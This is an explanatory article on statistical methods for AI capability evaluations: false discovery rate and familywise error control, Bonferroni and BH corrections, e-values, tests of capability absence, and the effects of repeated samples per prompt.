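# Controlling false discoveries in suites of AI capability evaluations

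## How repeated testing flags capabilities a model lacks

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do a particular kind of task, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or exploiting a known flaw in software. Developers usually run a suite of these tests on the same model, then report which capabilities it seems to have. Because a model's answers vary at random, chance alone will produce some false findings, and larger suites will produce more of them. False discovery rate control is a family of statistical methods that limit the expected share of reported findings that are false. These methods tolerate a few errors in order to detect more of the capabilities the model has.

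*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that some companies specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The companies then assess whether a new model has any of these capabilities, and use the results to help decide on safeguards and further development. Wrongly announcing that a model has such a capability can lead experts to waste time investigating it, or lead to needless restrictions on the model. Missing a real capability may well be worse, so requiring overwhelming evidence every time is not a good solution.

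### Why one prompt gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token and end with different answers. Evaluators can set the "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness, to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, answers are not repeatable in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding differs slightly, sometimes enough to change the output.

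This variation affects the outcomes that evaluators score. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a methodology for evaluating software-engineering systems, gives the example of a model that, given the same task twice, writes one program that passes every test and then one that fails. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each data-science prompt about 100 times and found patterns of instability that a single run misses.

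An evaluator wants to know the average chance, across the prompts, that a random response succeeds. A count of successes estimates that rate with error. If every response has a 0.10 chance of success, 50 responses will contain five successes on average, but about one run in eight will contain eight or more.

### From counts to flags

Evaluators turn scores into yes-or-no results, or flags, by setting a threshold. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for the previous generation, and so crossed an "alert threshold", which warns that a dangerous capability level is near. Experts then judged that the model had not reached the level itself, partly because it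 solved none of 13 harder challenges from end to end. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks counts as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

With a margin of one hundredth, another run might land on the other side of the threshold. Anthropic weighed the scores alongside other evidence, but a threshold does not by itself determine how often a model would cross it by chance.

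A hypothesis test does fix this. It begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence might refute. For a capability, a natural null is that the success rate is at most some threshold, say 0.10. The evaluator then computes a p-value, which is small when the result would be surprising under the null. Formally, a statistic p is a valid p-value if, whenever the null is true,

P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

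Suppose an evaluator collects one response to each of 50 prompts, and the responses are independent with the same chance of success. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least the observed number of successes when that chance is exactly 0.10. Nine successes give a p-value of 0.058 and ten give 0.025, so an evaluator who tests at the 5% level, rejecting the null when p is at most 0.05, will flag the capability at ten successes or more. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the true rate is at or below 0.10, because a capability with a true rate of 0.20, double the threshold, reaches ten successes in only about 56% of runs.

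### Forty tests at once

Suppose a suite tests 40 capabilities with 50 prompts each, and the null hypothesis for each test is that the model's success rate is at most 0.10. The model has 8 of the capabilities, meaning its true rate is above 0.10, and lacks the other 32. At the 5% level, each capability the model lacks has up to a 0.05 chance of being flagged, so the suite produces up to 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 spurious flags on average. If the tests detect each real capability 60% of the time, they also produce an average of 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 true flags. At that upper limit of 1.6 spurious flags, the evaluator can expect 6.4 flags in total, a quarter of them spurious.

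The 1.6 is an upper limit. Because successes come in whole numbers, the cutoff of ten gives a false positive rate of at most 2.5%, below the permitted 5%, and a capability whose true rate is far below 0.10 will hardly ever reach the cutoff. Tests with more responses can come closer to 5%, and an evaluator can state the upper limit without knowing the true rates.

Statisticians describe such errors with a few standard quantities. Write R for the number of flags in one run of the suite and V for the number of those that are spurious. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the spurious share in that run, counted as zero if there are no flags:

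FDP = V / max(R, 1).

The evaluator never observes V, and the FDP jumps about from run to run. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole evaluation:

FDR = E[FDP].

An FDR of 10% is thus a property of the procedure. In any single run the spurious share may be zero, or a half. An older and stricter quantity is the familywise error rate (FWER), which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) defines as the probability of any false positive across all the comparisons:

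FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The FDP is at most 1, and it is zero unless at least one flag is spurious, so the FDR is never higher than the FWER and can be lower. Uncorrected testing of the 40 capabilities has an FWER of about 81% if the tests are independent and each has a false positive rate of exactly 5%.

An evaluator could reduce the chance of at least one spurious flag to 5% by using the Bonferroni correction, which tests each capability at 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The cutoff would then rise from ten successes to thirteen, and the capability with a true rate of 0.20 would reach it in about 19% of runs instead of 56%. That is a large loss of sensitivity for an evaluator who is concerned about missing real capabilities. FDR control allows some spurious flags but limits their expected share of all flags.

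The share of flags that are spurious depends heavily on how many of the capabilities the model has. If it has only 2 of the 40, the expected number of spurious flags rises only slightly, from 1.6 to 38 × 0.05 = 1.9, while the expected number of true flags drops from 4.8 to 1.2. About 61% of the expected flags are then spurious, even though the tests are the same.

| Real capabilities (of 40) | Expected spurious flags | Expected true flags | Spurious share of expected flags | FDR | FWER |
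|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 25% | 23% | 81% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 61% | 56% | 86% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 100% | 87% | 87% |

The last two columns assume independent tests, each with a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The FDR is a little below the simple share because the FDR averages the proportion of flags that are false, while the simple share divides the average number of false flags by the average number of flags. When the model has none of the tested capabilities, any flag makes the FDP equal to 1, so the FDR equals the FWER.

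Testing at the 5% level means that each capability the model lacks has a 5% chance of being flagged. The fraction of flags that are wrong can be very different from 5%, as the table shows. An evaluator reading a list of flags wants to know that fraction, which also depends on how many of the tested capabilities the model really has. Nobody knows that number beforehand, but it may well be small in suites for dangerous capabilities. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use facts about its own deployment) and 1 of 4 in stealth.

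*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) shows the same arithmetic on real data. Gong and Wen tested 60 pairings of a type of prompt edit with a type of reasoning task to see which edits were associated with better or worse performance. Even if no pairing had a real association, testing at the 5% level would yield about three significant results. They found 11, of which 2 survived a correction for the FDR. The other nine associations may be real, but the evidence for each is too weak after accounting for the 60 tests, so Gong and Wen treat them as exploratory.

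### Attempts and versions multiply the tests

Testing many capabilities is the most visible form of repetition, but evaluators also repeat their attempts at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance by rewording prompts, adding tools or trying again. Suppose an evaluator tries five set-ups on a capability the model lacks, collects fresh responses for each, and flags the capability if any set-up passes at the 5% level. The chance of a false flag is then up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A report that describes only the best set-up will look the same as a report of a single test.

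Counting a challenge as solved after one success in many attempts has a related effect. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will be labeled as solving the challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and about 87% with 200. Whether that is an error depends on the claim. One genuine success shows that the model can solve the challenge, which may be what matters if the concern is a determined attacker with a large budget, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the success rate exceeds 0.10. Google DeepMind also varied the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, so two models with identical success rates could receive different labels.

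Testing several versions of a model also produces more false flags. Anthropic evaluates multiple snapshots of a model during training, and Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose the 40-capability suite is run on five snapshots, with fresh responses each time, and the model's abilities do not change between them. If a flag on any snapshot counts, each absent capability again has a chance of up to 23% of being flagged, and about 7.2 of the 32 will be flagged at least once. The tests also detect more of the real capabilities, about 7.9 of the 8, but the share of flagged capabilities that the model lacks rises from a quarter to nearly half. Anthropic uses a less crude rule, basing its final judgment on the release candidate together with the trend across snapshots. The calculation still applies to anyone who reads a series of results and remembers only the alarming ones.

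Comparing models with each other adds tests even faster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing them on 40 capabilities takes 600 tests. If the models did not differ at all, about 30 of those tests would still look significant at the 5% level.

### The procedures and their arrival in AI evaluation

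In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) and introduced a procedure for doing so, now known as BH, which sets the cutoff for a list of p-values according to how many of them are small. It became standard in fields such as genomics, where a single experiment can test thousands of genes. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2021) introduced a counterpart called e-BH, which uses e-values, another measure of evidence, instead of p-values. Its FDR guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, which is not true of BH in general.

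An e-value is a non-negative statistic e with E[e] ≤ 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the payoff of a $1 bet against the null. For example, suppose the null is that a model's success rate is at most 0.10, and a $1 ticket pays $10 if the model's next response succeeds and nothing if it fails. Under the null, the ticket pays at most 10 × 0.10 = $1 on average, so a bettor can't expect to profit. A large payoff is therefore evidence against the null. If the null is true, the probability that an e-value reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because a larger probability would push its average above 1. Large e-values thus serve the same purpose as small p-values, and an evaluator can build them up across batches of responses, as a gambler reinvests winnings.

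Most uses of these procedures on AI models date from 2025 and 2026, although researchers who compare machine-learning systems had long known about the underlying problem. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon and Pandeva, 2025) used e-values to score how likely individual responses were to be incorrect, rather than to flag capabilities. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applied FDR control to changes in a model's behavior after an intervention. The closest match to a capability suite is *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found FDRs of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 without statistical control, then applied e-BH to behavior patterns that AI agents had proposed. Its nulls have the same form as "success rate at most 0.10";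 for example, one states that a model summarizing a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. The patterns were mostly habits, such as hedging or writing longer recipes in French than in English, and none was a dangerous capability.

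## Stating what each flag claims and which tests count together

Before sampling any responses, an evaluator has to decide how high a success rate counts as having a capability, which prompts the claim covers, and which tests count together under one error rate. Each choice can change whether the same responses produce a flag. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can get almost any answer, and the stated error rate no longer holds.

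### Success rates and repeated tries

Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 50 independent responses. If the threshold is a success rate of 0.10, the evaluator does not flag the capability, because a model at that threshold would average five successes. If the threshold is 0.01, three successes are enough to reject the null at the 5% level, so the evaluator flags the capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability.

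A sensible threshold depends on who would use the capability. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try an exploit many times and see at once whether it worked. The success rate of a single response matters more for a novice following a laboratory protocol, who may have materials for only one attempt and no way to tell which of five answers is correct.

Some developers report a different quantity, pass@k, which is the share of prompts on which at least one of k responses succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists pass@5 results among one developer's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For a single prompt with success rate p, the expected value is

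pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The claim that pass@5 exceeds 0.10 is much weaker than the claim that the success rate exceeds 0.10. A model that succeeds in 2.1% of its responses to every prompt satisfies the first claim. Averages alone are also not enough to convert one figure into the other. Suppose two models each succeed in 10% of responses across 50 prompts. If the first has a 10% chance on every prompt, its expected pass@5 is 41%. If the second always solves five prompts and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is 10%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to pick the scoring rule that fits what they intend to measure, and to document it. Nine countries and the European Union issued this guidance.

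Published counts sometimes leave the unit unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts after drawing five responses to each. Four in 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 were bad.

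### A list of prompts or a kind of task

A fixed-list claim is about the model's average success rate on exactly the prompts in the suite. A population claim is about its average success rate over a wider collection from which the evaluator drew those prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these two averages "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026).

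The two claims can come apart. Suppose that 8% of the tasks in a population closely resemble published examples, and that a model succeeds in 80% of its responses to those tasks and 2% of its responses to the others. Its population rate is

0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.082,

which is below a threshold of 0.10. Now an evaluator draws 50 tasks at random, and six of them happen to resemble published examples. The average on that list is

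(6 × 0.80 + 44 × 0.02) / 50 = 0.114.

The model exceeds 0.10 on these prompts but not on tasks of this kind.

About 21% of random lists of 50 would contain six or more of the familiar tasks. Drawing more responses to each prompt does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.114 more precise. With very many responses per prompt, an evaluator who tests the fixed-list null at the 5% level and then reports the population claim would be wrong about this model 21% of the time. A test of the population claim has to treat the prompts as a random draw, which widens the margin of error. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

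The gap matters most when prompts differ a lot. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their success varied widely between questions. The pattern was reversed on logic problems. A population claim about the table problems therefore depends more on which questions the evaluator drew than one about the logic problems does.

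Even a valid population claim applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur compared two collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. When experts write the prompts by hand, the prompts aren't a random sample of any population, so the statistics directly support only the fixed-list claim. Extending that claim beyond the list requires expert judgment.

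### Showing presence and showing absence

An evaluator shows that a capability is present by rejecting the null that its success rate is at most 0.10. To show absence, the evaluator has to reject the reverse null, that the rate is at least 0.10.

With 50 independent responses and tests at the 5% level, showing that a capability is present takes ten or more successes, and showing that it is absent takes one or none. Two to nine successes establish neither. Correcting the presence tests for multiplicity widens this middle zone. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns in its own analysis that correction makes a positive finding harder to declare, but that a non-significant result afterwards is not evidence that the effect is zero. A reader who treats every unflagged capability as absent will make more mistakes as the correction gets stricter.

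Bukkapatnam and Karuturi worked out the statistics of absence claims in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Their exact tests give valid error rates at any number of trials. They also derived a sequential test. After each response, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be under a low rate and under the threshold rate, and stops once the comparison is decisive. When the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

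They then applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited absence claims were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered test often fails to establish absence even when the capability is absent. For example, the 50-response test above establishes a rate below 0.10 in about 91% of runs if the true rate is 0.01, but in only 28% if the true rate is 0.05.

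Zero successes in 50 responses is the strongest evidence of absence that a sample of that size can provide, but it still leaves rates up to about 6% compatible with the data at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of zero successes is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.058. The result is therefore enough to show that the rate is below a threshold of 0.10, but far too weak to show that it is below 0.01. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% takes 299 trials without a success if the model's true rate is 0.01, and 2,995 if it is 0.001.

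Kaur also calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs should change an evaluator's beliefs about a model's harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely as one with a rate of 1% to produce no harmful outputs in 520 trials, the size of a widely used benchmark. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

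These figures assume that the procedure could have found the capability. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure usually fails there, not finding the capability in another model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Trials also have to be independent, so a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

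*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capabilities. This is true of what a model might do with better prompts or tools that nobody has tried, but an evaluator can still bound the success rate under a stated set-up. A claim that a capability is absent should therefore name the set-up. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, adds that confidence in arguments for such claims should fall as scores approach the danger threshold.

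Some developers have claimed that a model lacks dangerous capabilities despite its high scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for concluding this about Gemini 2.5 Pro while publishing six multiple-choice results with no human comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human expert scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that the model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

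#### Claiming that every capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover evaluations of several capabilities together, using the Bonferroni and Simes corrections. With 40 absence claims, a threshold of 0.10 and a Bonferroni correction, each capability needs 64 responses without a success, compared with 29 for a single claim. The Simes test, in its basic form, sorts the m p-values and rejects the joint null if the i-th smallest is at most 0.05 × i/m for at least one i. For absence tests, the joint null is that the model has all 40 capabilities, so rejecting it shows only that at least one is missing.

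A developer usually wants to say that the model has none of the 40 capabilities. To support that claim, the evaluator must reject all 40 absence nulls, and can test each at 5% without a correction. If the model has at least one of the capabilities, the test for that capability will wrongly reject its null at most 5% of the time, so the developer will make the false claim at most 5% of the time. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, uses the same reasoning for a claim with two necessary parts and takes the larger of the two p-values.

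Passing every test is harder than passing any one of them. If all 40 true rates are 0.01, each 50-response test succeeds 91% of the time, but all 40 succeed together in only about 2% of runs if they are independent. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has a similar rule. To be treated as "similarly safe" to an older model, a new model must, among other conditions, score no higher on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. With ten independent benchmarks and no margin, a model identical to the old one would pass about once in 1,000 attempts.

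### Which tests form a family

A family is the set of tests that share one error limit. The choice of family can change which capabilities an evaluator flags, even when every p-value stays the same.

Suppose a suite has 10 cybersecurity tests and 30 biology tests, and the evaluator uses BH with an FDR limit of 10%. In a family of m tests, BH flags the R smallest p-values, where R is the largest number for which the R-th smallest is at most 0.10 × R/m. Six cybersecurity p-values are tiny, one is 0.03, and one biology p-value is 0.012. The rest are above 0.20.

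| Capability | p-value | One family of 40 | Families of 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in cybersecurity | Below 0.001 | Flag | Flag |
| A seventh in cybersecurity | 0.03 | No flag | Flag |
| One in biology | 0.012 | Flag | No flag |

In the joint family, the six strong cybersecurity results raise the cutoff to 0.0175, so the biology result is flagged. When biology is its own family, the result has to meet a cutoff of 0.0033. Splitting the suite therefore drops the biology flag and adds a cybersecurity flag with weaker evidence.

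This makes the family easy to manipulate. An evaluator could raise the cutoff for the first biology flag from 0.0033 to about 0.05 by adding 30 tests of trivial capabilities that the model plainly has to the original 30 biology tests. Adding 170 tests that no model could pass would instead lower the cutoff to 0.0005. An evaluator should fix the list in advance and leave out tests whose results are already certain.

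Splitting the tests into families also weakens the guarantee for the whole suite. Two families with an FDR limit of 10% each can have a combined FDR of up to 20%. If the model has none of the capabilities and the families are independent, the combined FDR can reach 19%. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) makes the same calculation for the FWER, where two families of tests at 5% each leave up to a 10% chance of at least one error.

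Pooling can also hide errors concentrated in one domain. If a joint family produces nine genuine cybersecurity flags and one spurious biology flag, the FDP is 10%, but the biology team's only flag is false. The most useful rule is to put tests in the same family when someone will read and act on their flags together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* follows a similar principle, grouping tests "by their claims, not by convenience". It corrects its 16 main tests together and puts 24 robustness checks in a separate family.

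Other papers group their tests differently. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies BH separately within each model, which suits a reader interested in one model. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) groups the results for each outcome across seven models, which is better for finding out which models improved. If the claim is that some model in a group differs from another, the tests of all pairs should be corrected together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false difference in 19.2% of runs without correction, and in 4.2% with Bonferroni.

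The same reasoning applies to versions of a model. A suite covering 40 capabilities has 40 tests if the announcement is that the release candidate has a capability, and 200 tests if the announcement is that at least one of five training snapshots had it.

For elicitation, the evaluator can either combine all the attempts into one valid test per capability or keep the search separate from the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the second approach, in which the evaluator tries out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and runs the final evaluation on the remaining items. Each capability then has only one test, however many set-ups the evaluator tries. However, with 50 items in total, only about 10 to 15 are left for that test.

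### How strict the correction should be

Controlling the FWER makes sense when a single error would invalidate the whole conclusion. If any one flag will halt a release, the developer has good reason to limit the chance of even one spurious flag. An FDR limit is better suited to a list of leads for experts to investigate, because the list is still useful if it contains some errors.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for lenient corrections in studies of how much a model helps people with harmful tasks, where overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They recommend reporting raw and corrected p-values side by side, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern.

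The issue had already come up in January 2024, when OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction, which he thought understated the risk, because the main question, whether access to the model made people more accurate, was obvious in advance. His objection is partly about which tests belong in the same family. A correction is needed when evaluators plan to announce uplift if any of several measures improves, but not when they test a single question fixed in advance.

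A rough calculation supports the case for leniency. Suppose 40 capabilities are tested with 50 responses each, and the true rate is exactly 0.10 for 32 of them and 0.20 for the other 8. Raising the cutoff from ten successes (uncorrected) to thirteen (Bonferroni) removes about 0.75 spurious flags on average and loses about 3 true ones. Bonferroni is worthwhile here only if a false alarm is at least roughly four times as bad as a miss. If only 2 of the 40 capabilities have the higher rate, Bonferroni removes about 0.9 spurious flags and loses about 0.7 true ones, so uncorrected testing is still better if a miss is more than about 20% worse than a false alarm.

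But the same argument would also justify not correcting at all. Without correction, nearly half of the expected flags in the case with two real capabilities are spurious, and experts who keep finding false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. An FDR limit of 10% or 20% is a reasonable compromise for flags that lead to further testing. Publishing the raw p-values lets readers who care about a different family of tests redo the correction.

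For absence claims, the argument for leniency reverses. A false discovery now means declaring a dangerous capability absent when it is present, which is the worse error, and a looser correction allows more of these. An FDR of 10% would permit, on average, a tenth of the capabilities on an "absent" list to be present, so strict control is easier to defend here. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the relative harm of the two errors. If an unsafe release is L times as harmful as a needless delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, a clean record must reduce those odds by a factor of L × O. With L at 100 and even odds, distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 915 clean trials. For rates a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

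### What reports and guidance ask for

Official guidance covers the uncertainty of each result much more than the number of results. The European Commission lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but its examples do not include correction for multiple tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends power analysis and reporting uncertainty, and calls preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) best practice. It excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. The Frontier Model Forum also asks for analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty.

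In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to give uncertainty measures and the number of runs, and to state what would falsify their conclusions and whether they preregistered those conditions. The checklist has no item on multiplicity. Reed and colleagues used it to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports stated concrete falsification conditions. On a shared virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals.

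Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both counts, an outside reader cannot compute a p-value or correct it for the other tests in the suite.

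## Turning repeated samples into valid evidence for one capability

After fixing a null hypothesis, an evaluator must combine the scored responses for each capability into one p-value or e-value. The guarantees of FDR procedures hold only if these inputs are valid. The calculation is simple if every response comes from a different prompt and the grader is always right. But most suites draw several responses to each prompt and use graders that make mistakes, and either problem can produce large e-values for a capability the model lacks.

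### A bet on each response

Suppose the null is that the success rate is at most 0.10, and the evaluator expects a capable model to succeed about 30% of the time. For each response, the evaluator divides the probability of the result at a rate of 0.3 by its probability at a rate of 0.1. This likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a success and 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for a failure. In betting terms, each success triples the stake and each failure shrinks it by 22%. If the true rate is exactly 0.10, the expected factor is

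0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1.

If the true rate is lower, successes are rarer and the expected factor is below 1, so the bet is valid for every rate that the null allows. With independent responses, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. After n responses with s successes, the evaluator therefore has the e-value

E = 3ˢ × 0.778ⁿ⁻ˢ.

The likelihood ratio is one case of a more general bet. Let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p₀ be the threshold. Each response then multiplies the stake by

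1 + L(Y − p₀),

where L is the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 1/p₀. Setting L to 2.22 gives the factors 3 and 0.778. Setting it to 10, the maximum here, stakes everything on each response, so a single failure reduces the e-value to zero for good. Y can also be a partial score between 0 and 1. The responses don't even have to be independent: *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) requires only that each score has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were.

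The best L depends on the true success rate, which the evaluator doesn't know. A bet designed for a rate of 0.3 typically grows by about 17% per response if the true rate is 0.3, but by only 2% if it is 0.2. At a true rate of 0.2, a bet designed for that rate would grow by 4.5% per response. After 50 responses it would typically reach 9, while the bet designed for 0.3 would reach 2.5. If the true rate is 0.15, which is still above the threshold, the bet designed for 0.3 tends to shrink, and the evaluator will usually fail to detect the capability.

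An evaluator can hedge by averaging the e-values from several choices of L, or by setting L for each response using only the earlier ones. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, simulated both approaches on normally distributed data and found that, in large samples, the e-values grew about as fast as those from a bet that used the true parameter. The evaluator can't choose the best L after seeing all the responses, because the e-value would never fall below 1 and would exceed 1 whenever the observed success rate was above the threshold.

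### Exact p-values and how to convert them

The p-value in the earlier 50-response examples is the exact binomial p-value:

p = P(S ≥ s), where S is binomial with n trials and rate p₀.

The p-value has to include the probability of the observed count. Ramdas and Wang print the formula as 1 − F(s), where F(s) is the probability of s or fewer successes, which leaves that count out. The omission makes no difference for continuous data, but for nine successes in 50 the formula gives 0.025 instead of 0.058, so an evaluator using it would wrongly reject the null at the 5% level.

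A calibrator is a function that turns any valid p-value into a valid e-value. A common family is

e = k × pᵏ⁻¹, for a k between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance.

To see why this works, suppose the null is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected e-value is then the area under the curve k × pᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1. A more conservative p-value tends to be larger, and the curve slopes downward, so the expected e-value is still at most 1. The reciprocal 1/p is not a valid e-value because the area under its curve is infinite.

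The table compares the two e-values for 50 independent responses, with k set to 1/2.

| Successes in 50 | Exact p-value | Likelihood-ratio e-value | Calibrated e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.058 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.0032 | 38 | 8.8 |
| 13 | 0.0010 | 146 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.00028 | 563 | 30 |

Rejecting the null in a single test at the 5% level takes 10 successes with the p-value, 12 with the likelihood-ratio e-value and 14 with the calibrated e-value, since an e-value must reach 20. An evaluator with a single test and a fixed number of independent responses should therefore use the p-value. E-values are worthwhile when tests depend on one another in unknown ways or when evidence arrives in batches. Calibration is useful when only a p-value is available, for example from another team's report. Ramdas and Wang advise against converting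 back and forth, since each conversion loses evidence. With k at 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, which converts back to a p-value of 0.2.

### Several samples on one prompt

Multiplying factors is valid only if each new response is a fresh test of the null. For a population claim, which covers the wider collection that the prompts came from, a second response to the same prompt is not a fresh test, because if the first response succeeded, the prompt is probably one of the easier ones and the second is more likely to succeed too.

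Suppose a model always solves a tenth of the prompts in a population and never solves the rest. Its population rate is exactly 0.10, so the null is true. An evaluator draws prompts at random, takes ten samples on each, and multiplies all the factors as if the samples were independent. A solved prompt contributes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and an unsolved one contributes 0.778¹⁰ = 0.081. The expected factor per prompt is

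0.1 × 59,049 + 0.9 × 0.081 ≈ 5,905,

when it should be at most 1.

With 50 prompts, the naive e-value exceeds 11,000 whenever the evaluator draws ten or more solvable prompts, which happens in about 2.5% of evaluations. A valid e-value would get that high less than once in 11,000 evaluations. The p-value is also invalid. An exact binomial test at the 5% level that treats the 500 responses as independent will flag this model about 23% of the time.

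Smaller differences between prompts also cause trouble. If a prompt has its own success rate r, the expected factor from m samples on it is

(1 + L(r − p₀))ᵐ.

The evaluator then has to average this over prompts. For two samples, when the population rate equals p₀, the average works out as

1 + L² × V,

where V is the variance of r between prompts. The expected factor therefore exceeds 1 whenever success rates differ at all. Suppose that half the prompts have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 0.2. V is then 0.01, and with L at 2.22 the expected factor is 1.049 per prompt. That looks harmless, but over 50 prompts the expected e-value grows to 1.049⁵⁰, or about 11.

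Real models can vary far more than this between prompts. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, using two prompt templates. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The median intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between problems, was 0.744. At that value, the 495 runs for one model and template give about as much information about new problems as 125 independent runs would.

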